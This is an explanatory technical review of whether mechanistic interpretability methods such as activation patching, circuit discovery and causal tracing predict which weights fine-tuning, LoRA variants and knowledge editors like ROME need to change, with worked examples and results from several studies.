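# Can knowledge of a model's mechanisms predict which weights fine-tuning must change?

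## What fine-tuning changes and what mechanistic analysis measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which get their values from a long first round of training on text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller collection of examples, for instance so that it follows instructions or declines harmful requests. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a trained network arrives at its outputs and try to trace a given behaviour to particular parts of the network.

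If an analyst has found the parts of a model that produce some behaviour, an engineer who wants to change that behaviour might train only those parts and freeze everything else. If this works, fine-tuning could take less compute and do less damage to unrelated abilities, and an auditor would know where to look for the effects of training. Researchers disagree about how well it works, partly because they are comparing measurements of different things.

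### The weight matrices and the gradient step

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers, for every token in its input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vectors as input and adds its output to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream.

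Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel, each with its own slice of four matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K determine which tokens a head draws on. The model multiplies one token's query by another token's key, and a high product means that the first token draws strongly on the second. The value matrix W_V extracts what the head will copy from the source token, and the output matrix W_O transforms it into what the head adds to the destination token's vector. As Elhage and colleagues point out, what a head copies therefore depends only on the product W_O·W_V, so doubling every entry of one matrix and halving every entry of the other leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

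The MLP block works on each token separately. In the Llama-style models of *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), a common modern design, it has three matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

The up and gate matrices each map the token's vector x to a longer vector. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the gate scales each entry of the up matrix's output. The down matrix maps the result back to the original length. Researchers call each entry of the longer vector a neuron.

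For example, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has token vectors with 4,096 entries and MLP vectors with 14,336, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A query matrix therefore has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, and each of the three MLP matrices has 58.7 million. The key and value matrices are smaller than the query matrix, so the MLP holds about four fifths of the weights in a layer.

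Training changes these matrices by gradient descent. The trainer runs the model on some examples, measures the error with a loss function L, and computes for each weight how L would respond to a small change in it. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers L:

W ← W − η · ∂L/∂W

Here η is the learning rate. For a matrix that turns an input x into an output h = Wx, the derivative for the weight in row i and column j is (∂L/∂h_i)·x_j, summed over the tokens in the batch. A weight moves far if its input is large and the loss is sensitive to its output. Few of these sums are exactly zero, so an unrestricted step changes nearly every weight in the model, many by a negligible amount. Adam, a popular optimizer, makes the steps more even in size by dividing each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size.

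### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight is free to move. The weight update, ΔW for a single matrix, is the difference between its values after training and before. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, objected to the cost: each fine-tuned version of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, is another 175 billion numbers to store. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes W and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices:

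W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d by k matrix, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r limits how many independent directions the update can use, and the constant α sets the update's scale. For the 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix above, full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter trains 8 × 4,096 numbers in each of B and A, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Whether so few directions are enough depends on the task and the amount of data. Although LoRA restricts the directions in which W can move, the product BA is still a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so merging the adapter into W changes practically every entry.

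Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so W′ equals W at first. Because the gradient for A contains B as a factor and the gradient for B contains A, only B changes at the first step. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapter as a gradient compressor that reduces the gradient of the full matrix to a few directions, which are random at first, and then expands it again. The engineer also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the MLP layers, for simplicity and to save parameters. Since the MLP weights were frozen, the fact that they didn't change is not evidence about which weights the tasks needed to change.

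### Patching and circuits

Interpretability researchers usually start from activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on a given input. Activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces the output of one MLP layer with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that layer's output carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information is located. It doesn't reveal the processing that both prompts share, such as handling English or sentences about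 places.

What an activation patch tests depends on its direction. Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore a behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the activations they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two tests can give different results. If an output requires both A and B, restoring only one does not restore the output, but breaking either one destroys it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one restores the output, but breaking only one has no effect. Real models contain this second kind of structure. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads make up for part of what was lost, about 70% in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for idealised cases that patching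 one site at a time can also miss interactions between sites altogether.

Every patch needs its own run of the model, which becomes expensive when there are millions of neurons to test. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a cheaper estimate that treats the output as a straight-line function of each activation a:

effect of the patch ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

The derivative of the measured output, m, is taken on the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each activation. In Nanda's example, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and in the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag. Here m is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". As an invented example, suppose one entry of a head's output is 1.0 on the clean prompt and 0.2 on the corrupted one, and the derivative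 is 2.5. The estimated effect of patching that entry is (1.0 − 0.2) × 2.5 = 2.0. The approximation is decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two classes of cases in which it misses components that matter, and recommend using it to narrow down the candidates before real patching.

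The attribution patching formula and the gradient step both contain the sensitivity of the output, or of the loss, to an activation. This is one reason to expect that components with high patching scores will also change in training. But the gradient step multiplies this sensitivity by the weight's input, whereas attribution patching multiplies it by the difference in the activation between two prompts. A component that has the same activation on both prompts therefore scores zero, even if fine-tuning changes its weights substantially.

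Researchers combine many such measurements to assemble a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, automate the search by scoring every connection with the straight-line estimate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring only the head does not repair it, but restoring only the neuron does, because the neuron's saved output already includes the head's contribution. An analyst who ran only the restoring experiment would report the neuron as the whole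 circuit and miss the head.

### Four questions

Discussions of where a behaviour "is" in a model often run together four questions.

- Which weights compute the behaviour now? Ablation (zeroing a part) and patching address this, for the model as it stands.
- Which weights move in unrestricted training? Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the answer for one particular run.
- Which restricted sets are sufficient? Here someone has to free only that set, train, and see whether the model reaches the target.
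- Which sets are necessary? A set is necessary if training fails whenever it is frozen, no matter what else is free.

One successful run shows that a set of weights is sufficient, but showing that it is necessary requires ruling out every alternative. Interpretability researchers commonly check a localization by editing the identified component and observing that the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that this check does not establish whether edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localization, whether the component was necessary, or whether it was the best place to edit.

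### A model with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to separate the four questions. Let y = w2·w1·x, the one-dimensional version of a value matrix followed by an output matrix. With w1 = 2, w2 = 3 and x = 1, the output is 6, and fine-tuning should raise it to 12.

Zeroing either weight sends the output to 0. Ablation ranks them equally, and both are necessary for the present behaviour.

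With the squared error (12 − y)² as the loss, the derivative is −2·(12 − 6)·3 = −36 for w1 and −2·(12 − 6)·2 = −24 for w2. Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, so the first gradient step changes the smaller weight more, in the ratio 3:2. At a learning rate of 0.01, this step takes w1 to 2.36, w2 to 3.24 and the output to about 7.65. If training instead uses very small steps, w2² − w1² stays at 5 throughout, and the weights converge to about 3.12 and 3.84.

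Freezing one of them changes where training ends and leaves the output the same:

| Free to train | Final w1 | Final w2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.12 | 3.84 | 12 |
| w1 only | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| w2 only | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Fine-tuning can succeed by changing either weight alone, so it doesn't have to change any particular one, even though ablation had shown that the model needs both. One could argue that w1 is the better weight to change because it has to move by only 2, while w2 has to move by 3, but ablation doesn't measure this difference.

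Even the 3:2 ratio depends partly on the optimizer, so the update can differ when the function and target stay the same. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes in its analysis of adapters that Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With Adam, the first step would be equal for both weights, and if they kept moving at the same speed, they would reach 3 and 4.

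The weights in the example are interchangeable, but they would not be if w2 started at 0 instead of 3. Training w1 alone could then never reach the target, because its output would be multiplied by zero, so w2 would have to be trainable. Inspecting the model before training would be enough to predict this. Knowledge of a mechanism can therefore determine which weights must change, at least where a zero weight blocks a path. LoRA's matrix B also starts at zero, which is why matrix A receives no gradient at first.

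### The same gaps in language models

The answers differ in trained models too. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the mathematics and general-purpose versions of Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights. They ranked the output channels of the models' matrices by how much the activations differed on the same inputs, and again by how much the weights differed. The top 1% of one ranking shared between 3.8% and 5.6% of its channels with the top 1% of the other, compared with 1% expected by chance. The rankings are therefore related, but using activations to guess the most-changed channels would be wrong about 95% of the time. Some of the mismatch may arise because both models were fine-tuned from the same earlier model, so the differences between them combine the effects of two rounds of training.

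One reason for such a mismatch is that a component's activations can change when its inputs change, even if its own weights do not. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore copies weights instead of activations from an instruction-tuned model into the base model, one head or neuron at a time, and measures how much of an internal signal for instruction-following this restores. The likely sources of the signal were in shallow layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered it and passed it on.

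*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) tested whether activation patching can identify which layers to train. Asiaee fully fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, separately on three sets of questions, then patched activations from each fine-tuned model into the base model on the same input. Of the 408 candidate components (384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks), patching five recovered 93% of the improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and all of it on the biomedical questions of PubMedQA, but only 34% on the school mathematics of GSM8K. Asiaee then trained LoRA adapters of equal size, some in the layers that patching favoured and some in randomly chosen layers. Adapters in the favoured layers did better on MMLU and PubMedQA, but by less than the variation between runs, and did worse on GSM8K.

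That is weaker evidence against localization than it looks. Asiaee chose the layers by the scores of their attention heads alone, although MLP blocks took most of the top places in the ranking. And 89% of the improvement on MMLU came from predicting the marker that ends an answer, which is hardly a specialist skill. The paper's mathematics survives both reservations. Let δ be the distance between the outputs of the patched model and those of the fully fine-tuned one, and ε the distance between the patched model and some model that restricted training could produce. Then for that restricted model

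restricted loss ≤ fully fine-tuned loss + c·(δ + ε)

where c measures how steeply the loss depends on the outputs. Patching experiments bear on δ. They leave ε open, since it depends on which weights are free and what those weights can express.

Researchers hold three views on how an engineer should choose which components to train. The first is that a model's mechanisms show where to train, so the engineer should locate the components behind a behaviour, tune those and freeze the rest. The second is that training or editing can change a behaviour somewhere other than where the model computes it, so the location of the computation is a poor guide. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue instead, in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, that training determines which components will matter, and that an analyst can forecast them from the starting weights and the training data.

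## The case that finding the mechanism shows where to train

Locate-then-tune is most attractive when a behaviour depends on only a few dozen attention heads and a few hundred neurons, out of hundreds of thousands of components. Training only those should teach the behaviour as well as full fine-tuning does, while using less compute and doing less damage to other skills.

Training fewer weights saves memory. Training with Adam stores a gradient and two running averages for each trained weight, so full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights stores 24 billion extra numbers, while training 3% of the weights stores 0.72 billion. The saving in time is smaller, because training still requires running the whole model forwards and passing gradients back to the earliest trainable layer.

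Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, cite earlier findings that fine-tuning often strengthens circuits already in the model instead of building new ones. If that is right, training the weights outside the circuit adds little, and training only the small set inside it could work as well as training them all. Freezing the outside weights also helps preserve whatever else they do, though not completely, because their inputs can still change.

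The view requires only that training the located components works better than training other sets of the same size, even if others would also work.

### The procedure and its controls

Studies differ in the details, but the procedure usually goes like this:

1. Choose training examples of the target behaviour, and set aside tests of that behaviour and of unrelated skills.
2. Rank the model's components by how much they matter to the behaviour. The scores can come from patching, from ablation or from a short round of training.
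3. Choose a budget, such as the top 3% of attention heads.
4. Freeze everything else. In a softer version, every layer gets a LoRA adapter and the high-ranking layers get a higher rank.
5. Train, using validation data to choose the learning rate.
6. Test the target behaviour and the unrelated skills, and compare the results with those of full fine-tuning or plain LoRA.

A good result doesn't show that the ranking helped, because any small set of components might have done as well. The experimenter should repeat the run with a random set of components that has as many trainable weights as the located set, since extra capacity alone could explain a gain. Each set also needs its own learning-rate search. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) found in *LOFIT* that training fewer heads requires a higher learning rate, so a rate that suits one set can make another perform worse.

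### Early results

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model, searched for a small set of weights, and copied the new values of only those weights into the original model, a technique they called grafting. Copying about 0.01% of the weights was enough to carry over more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. However, the search required a model that had already been fine-tuned.

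In LoFiT, Yin and colleagues chose where to train before the main training run. With at most 500 examples per task, they first trained scaling factors on the output of every attention head, under a penalty that pushes unneeded factors towards zero. They kept the heads with the largest factors, discarded the factors, and trained a vector to add to each chosen head's output. In Llama 2 7B, a 3% budget selects 32 of the 1,024 heads. Because the original weights stay frozen, LoFiT is strictly speaking a way to select activations rather than weights.

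They tested three models on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MQuAKE (reasoning from an invented fact) and CLUTRR (working out family relationships). Across the nine combinations of model and task, the average score was 73.4% with the selected heads and 69.4% with random heads. The advantage was 6.4 percentage points on TruthfulQA, 4.9 on MQuAKE and only 0.5 on CLUTRR. Heads selected for a different task could do worse than random ones. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 13B scored 56.7% with the heads selected for that task, 54.3% with random heads and 49.0% with the heads selected for MQuAKE.

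This ranking comes from training on the task. Yin and colleagues also tried a static ranking, which scored each head of the original model by how well a simple classifier could tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the head's activations. Fine-tuning the heads this static ranking selected gave an average of 71.9%, so it achieved a little over half of the learned ranking's advantage over random placement.

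With 10% of the heads, LoFiT's average on each model was between 1.2 points below and 1.5 points above LoRA's, although LoRA trained more than 200 times as many parameters. RED is a closer comparison because it scales and shifts activations throughout the model without selecting any. It trained about 20 times as many parameters as LoFiT and scored within about a point of it. Localization therefore made the update much smaller here, but not much more accurate.

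### Giving some layers a higher rank

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used circuits to decide which layers should get a higher LoRA rank. Earlier circuit studies had mostly fine-tuned models on tasks the models could already do. Wang and colleagues instead chose five kinds of mathematics that their main model, the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, did poorly on before fine-tuning: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions.

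The nodes of their circuits are components such as attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are the connections between them. They scored every edge with a refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the clean and corrupted activations, and kept the top 5%. During fine-tuning, edges entered and left the circuit at two to three times the rate of nodes, so training mostly changed the connections between components already in use.

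The CircuitLoRA method compares the model's circuit before and after fine-tuning and adds up the edge changes in each layer. The five layers with the largest totals get adapters of rank 32, and the other 19 get rank 8. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Plain LoRA, rank 16 | Higher rank in 5 random layers | Higher rank in 5 circuit layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
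| Multiplication and division | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Sequences | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

Over these and four other ranges of addition and subtraction, CircuitLoRA beat plain LoRA by an average of 2.5 points with somewhat fewer trainable parameters, and beat random placement by 4.0 points with the same number of parameters. Wang and colleagues also tried a larger version with ranks of 32 and 64, but the parameter count they give for it is lower than plain LoRA's at rank 32, so one of those figures must be wrong.

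The learning rate might explain the advantage over random placement, though capacity can't. Wang and colleagues set a separate rate for the circuit layers on each task. For sequences, where the gain was largest, that rate was twice the one they used for plain LoRA. They don't give the rate for the randomly chosen layers. If those layers trained at the standard rate, some of the 4.0-point advantage comes from tuning the learning rate. They also didn't test unrelated skills, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training damaged them.

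A bigger problem for prediction is that CircuitLoRA needs the circuit of a model already fine-tuned on the task, so its ranking is not a forecast. The engineer has to complete one training run to learn where to put the capacity in the next. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that layers whose connections changed a lot in one run are good places for extra rank in another.

Wang and colleagues came closer to a prediction on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, where they merged the circuits for the separate operations and used them to choose layers for the combined task. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.2% when they used the combined task's own circuit, 62.3% with random layers and 61.1% with plain LoRA at rank 16. An engineer using this method would still need models fine-tuned on the separate operations, but not one fine-tuned on the combination.

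Zhang, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *IFCLoRA*, set all the ranks before fine-tuning starts. They run 128 task examples through the frozen model, zero the output of each attention matrix in turn, and measure how much the outputs of the next 15 matrices change. The results form a network of influences. A matrix gets a high flow score f if much influence reaches it from the model's input and much passes from it towards the output. The importance score I combines this with g, a measure of how sensitive the loss is to the matrix's output:

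I = f^0.75 · g^0.25

The score is the product of the two factors, so a matrix scores well only if both are high. The method then assigns ranks between 2 and 32, with an average of 8. It initializes each adapter along the directions in which its matrix's output shifted during the zeroing experiments. As in the original LoRA experiments, MLP layers get no adapters.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.5% with the full method, up from 67.8% with plain LoRA, and Llama 2 7B scored 55.6%, up from 42.1%. To isolate the effect of placement, Zhang and colleagues removed the special starting directions and shuffled the ranks among the matrices.

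| Ranks | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 67.8 | 42.1 |
| Unequal, shuffled | 68.8 | 46.4 |
| Unequal, placed by score | 71.1 | 51.7 |

About a third of the gain on Llama 3.1 and nearly half of the gain on Llama 2 remained after the shuffling, so that part did not depend on finding the right matrices. The remaining 2.3 points on Llama 3.1 and 5.3 on Llama 2 did depend on placement, which Zhang and colleagues chose from measurements taken before the model was fine-tuned on the task. They matched the total rank but not the exact number of weights, which matters for Llama 3.1 because its key and value matrices are smaller than the others. In Llama 2 7B all four attention matrices are the same size, so shuffling doesn't change the number of weights, and placement helped more there.

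Most of IFCLoRA's gain over plain LoRA can be achieved without tracing influences. In the same experiments, LoRA+, which keeps ranks equal and gives matrix B a higher learning rate than matrix A, reached 71.3% and 52.0%, closing about three quarters of the gap between plain LoRA and the full IFCLoRA method on both models. GoRA, which sets ranks from gradients without tracing influences, came within 0.3 points of IFCLoRA on Llama 3.1 and 1.4 points on Llama 2. These results suggest that tracing the flow of information adds little, if anything, to what the gradient already provides.

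### Training only the located components

Prakash and colleagues followed the strict version of the procedure, freezing everything outside the located set. They used GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems built from 100 templates. A solution can take many steps, so they had to find the token where it goes wrong before looking for components.

For each problem, they collected one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model. The model generated one greedily, by always taking the most likely token, and the other by random sampling. They then gave the model longer and longer beginnings of the sampled solution and had it finish each one greedily. The pivotal token is the first one that flips the final answer. In one problem about a class with 38 girls, 6 of them absent, the solution mentions the absent girls and continues with "but". The model then reaches the right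 answer if the next token is "the" and a wrong answer if it is "no".

The next step finds components that favour the right token. Every query, key and value head and every MLP neuron gets a number m between 0 and 1, which changes its output h to

h′ = (1 + m)·h

A component with m = 1 therefore has twice its usual effect. Prakash and colleagues trained these numbers to increase the difference between the right token's score and the wrong token's, with a penalty that keeps most of the numbers at zero. The components that remain switched on are the circuit, or mask. Finally, they removed the doubling and trained only those components' weights for 50 gradient steps to increase the same difference. The table shows the accuracy gains in percentage points.

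| Model | Components in the mask | Only the mask trained | All components trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

The two middle columns of gains are directly comparable because they share the same data and objective. Training only the mask gained 7.2 points on average, and training everything gained 7.5, so the located components were sufficient for nearly all of the improvement from this kind of training. The choice of token mattered more than the choice of components. When Prakash and colleagues used the first token at which the two solutions differ, training the mask gained only 2.6 to 4.1 points.

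Prakash and colleagues did not train a random mask of the same size. Since freezing almost all the components reduced performance so little, many other small sets might well have worked too. The LoRA column can't show whether they would have. The researchers searched for a good LoRA learning rate but kept the rank at 16, and they trained the adapters on different data with a different objective.

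The mask percentages also understate the size of the update, because they count a single neuron and a whole attention head as one component each. For Gemma 2 9B, the search selected an average of 337 of the 672 query heads, along with 194 key heads, 135 value heads and 649 neurons. Each head has 3,584 × 256 weights, so the selected heads hold about 610 million weights, or between 6% and 7% of the model. The number of neurons selected also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 449.

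### Damage to other skills

Even if many small sets of components learn equally well, an engineer might still prefer the located one if it does less harm to other skills. Prakash and colleagues checked this with MMLU, TriviaQA (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA. After training on the pivotal tokens, scores changed by −0.6 to +2.0 points, the same range with and without the mask. The mask did help with the cruder choice of tokens, where Gemma 2 9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA when training could change every component, and 0.4 when it could change only those in the mask.

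Yin and colleagues ran a similar test of LoFiT. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA and measured its average score on three other sets of questions. The average rose from 60.0% to 60.5% with LoFiT and fell to 58.8% with LoRA. They didn't test LoFiT on randomly chosen heads in this comparison, so the benefit could come from the update being very small rather than from its location.

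Localization can also help decide which layers to protect. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) studied Llama 2 7B with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the input and then restores clean activations one at a time. They located the model's general knowledge mainly in the lower layers, so they penalised changes there more heavily. In a separate check, they trained only a few layers on mathematics. Training the lowest six raised accuracy on simple arithmetic problems from 3.3% to 11.1% but lowered MMLU from 44.0% to 41.7%. Training the highest six raised arithmetic accuracy to 17.2% and barely changed MMLU.

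This is good evidence for sparing the lower layers of that model, but it fits poorly with the locate-then-tune view. Causal tracing had also placed the original model's mathematical skill in the lower layers, so an engineer who trained where the skill was would have picked the worse layers. The finished method doesn't use the measured scores either. It applies a fixed penalty schedule that is strong in the lowest third of the layers and fades out over the middle third, and the paper does not compare this with a shuffled schedule.

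### Which part of the mechanism to train

Most of these rankings score a component by its effect on the output or the loss. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that this often picks the wrong part of the mechanism. They study how models recall facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Some MLP layers look up the fact and add it to the vector for the athlete's name. Later heads and MLP layers extract the sport from that vector and turn it into an answer. Retraining the extraction stage can change the answer to one form of question but leave the fact stored, so the model can still use it to answer other questions.

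To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and selected the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They then trained only those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, adding terms to the loss to preserve other facts and performance on ordinary text. Their controls were the most thorough of any study in this group. They also trained components selected by causal tracing (which the fact editor ROME relies on), components selected by attribution patching, random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model. The located and random sets had the same number of weights, and Guo and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for three representative sets.

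The results are averages over Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. On multiple-choice questions, a format not used in training, the models with retrained lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. Guo and colleagues then tried to recover the old facts by retraining each model on the true sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts in the models with retrained lookup layers, and up to 63% in the models where training had changed the components selected by causal tracing. In the latter models, a classifier could still identify the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

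The methods differed on the relearning test for only one task. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player at once, retraining on half of the players brought back the old answers for the other half, whichever components had been edited. For a broader set of facts, CounterFact, the old answers did not return under any method. The multiple-choice advantage still held on CounterFact, where Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers differently, by tracing which MLP layers affect the answer through the extraction components.

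These experiments support locate-then-tune when the analyst knows what each stage of the mechanism does. They give little support to choosing components by their effect on the output, since training those components often did no better than training the whole model. The lookup layers also would not have been a good guess at where unrestricted optimization acts. When Guo and colleagues ran a search that could remove facts by zeroing any weight in the model, it zeroed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights.

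## The case that a behaviour can be changed away from where it is computed

Knowledge editing allows a sharp test of whether locating a computation shows where to change it, because each edit targets a single fact, such as the city the Space Needle is in, and changes only one or a few specified weight matrices. If the location of a computation determined where to change it, edits would work best in the layers that matter most to the model's recall of the fact. Researchers who doubt this argue that edits can work in many layers, regardless of which ones the model uses for recall.

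### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced both causal tracing and the editing method that most later work builds on. Causal tracing compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves the activations at every token and layer.
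2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before they enter the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one saved activation at one token and layer, and lets the model continue from there.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

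Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP outputs at that token had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Effects were also strong in the upper layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

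Meng and colleagues then repeated the tracing with the MLP blocks frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring a low layer no longer helped much, so the low layers act through the MLP blocks above them. They inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

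### ROME's rank-one edit

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues wrote new facts into a single MLP block. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the block's down matrix W as a store of key–value pairs. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and it identifies the subject. The value v = Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream, and it carries facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor needs a new matrix Ŵ that turns the Space Needle's key k* into a new value v*, while disturbing the other keys K and their values V as little as possible:

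minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

This problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The term v* − Wk* is the gap between the desired value and the value W currently returns for k*. The matrix C = KKᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, measures how strongly the neurons fire, alone and together, on ordinary text. Multiplying the key by C⁻¹ steers the update away from directions in which other keys tend to be large. The denominator scales the update so that the edited matrix maps k* to exactly v*. The update has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

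A made-up example with two neurons shows the effect of C. Suppose the first neuron is much more active in ordinary text, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k* = (1, 1), then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. The input (1, 0), which activates only the first neuron, gets 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the change. The input (0, 1), which activates only the second, gets 80%, and k* gets all of it.

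ROME computes k* by averaging the subject's key over texts with different random words before it. It finds v* by gradient descent on the vector itself, searching for an MLP output that makes "Paris" the likely answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". This search helps explain why ROME can work at many depths, since at whichever layer it edits, it searches for a vector that the later layers will turn into the new answer.

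On 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the question was paraphrased. Fine-tuning one layer with Adam achieved 99.6% and 82.1%. MEMIT, the successor to ROME, writes many facts at once and spreads the change across several neighbouring layers.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

On average, causal tracing points to the early and middle layers, and edits to those layers work. This agreement could be a coincidence, so Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with edit success for each fact.

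They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true statement with a false replacement. One of its edits moves the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. For each fact they measured how much of the lost probability each layer's MLP activations restored, using a window of five layers. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and computed a rewrite score:

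rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. Some peaks were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, for instance. ROME's edits at layer 6 still had an average rewrite score of 99%. Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to explain the differences in rewrite score.

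| Used to predict ROME's rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing explains a further 0.1% of the variance. The 94.7% explained by layer probably mostly reflects ROME's failure at layer 28, the last layer tested, since its average score was above 96% at every other layer. Among those other layers, there was very little variation for tracing to explain.

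This ceiling can't explain the whole result, because Hase and colleagues also tried methods and problems where success varied more. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested fine-tuning one layer and fine-tuning five adjacent layers, both using Adam with a limit on how far any weight could move. They applied all four methods to variants of the editing problem that resemble causal tracing to different degrees.

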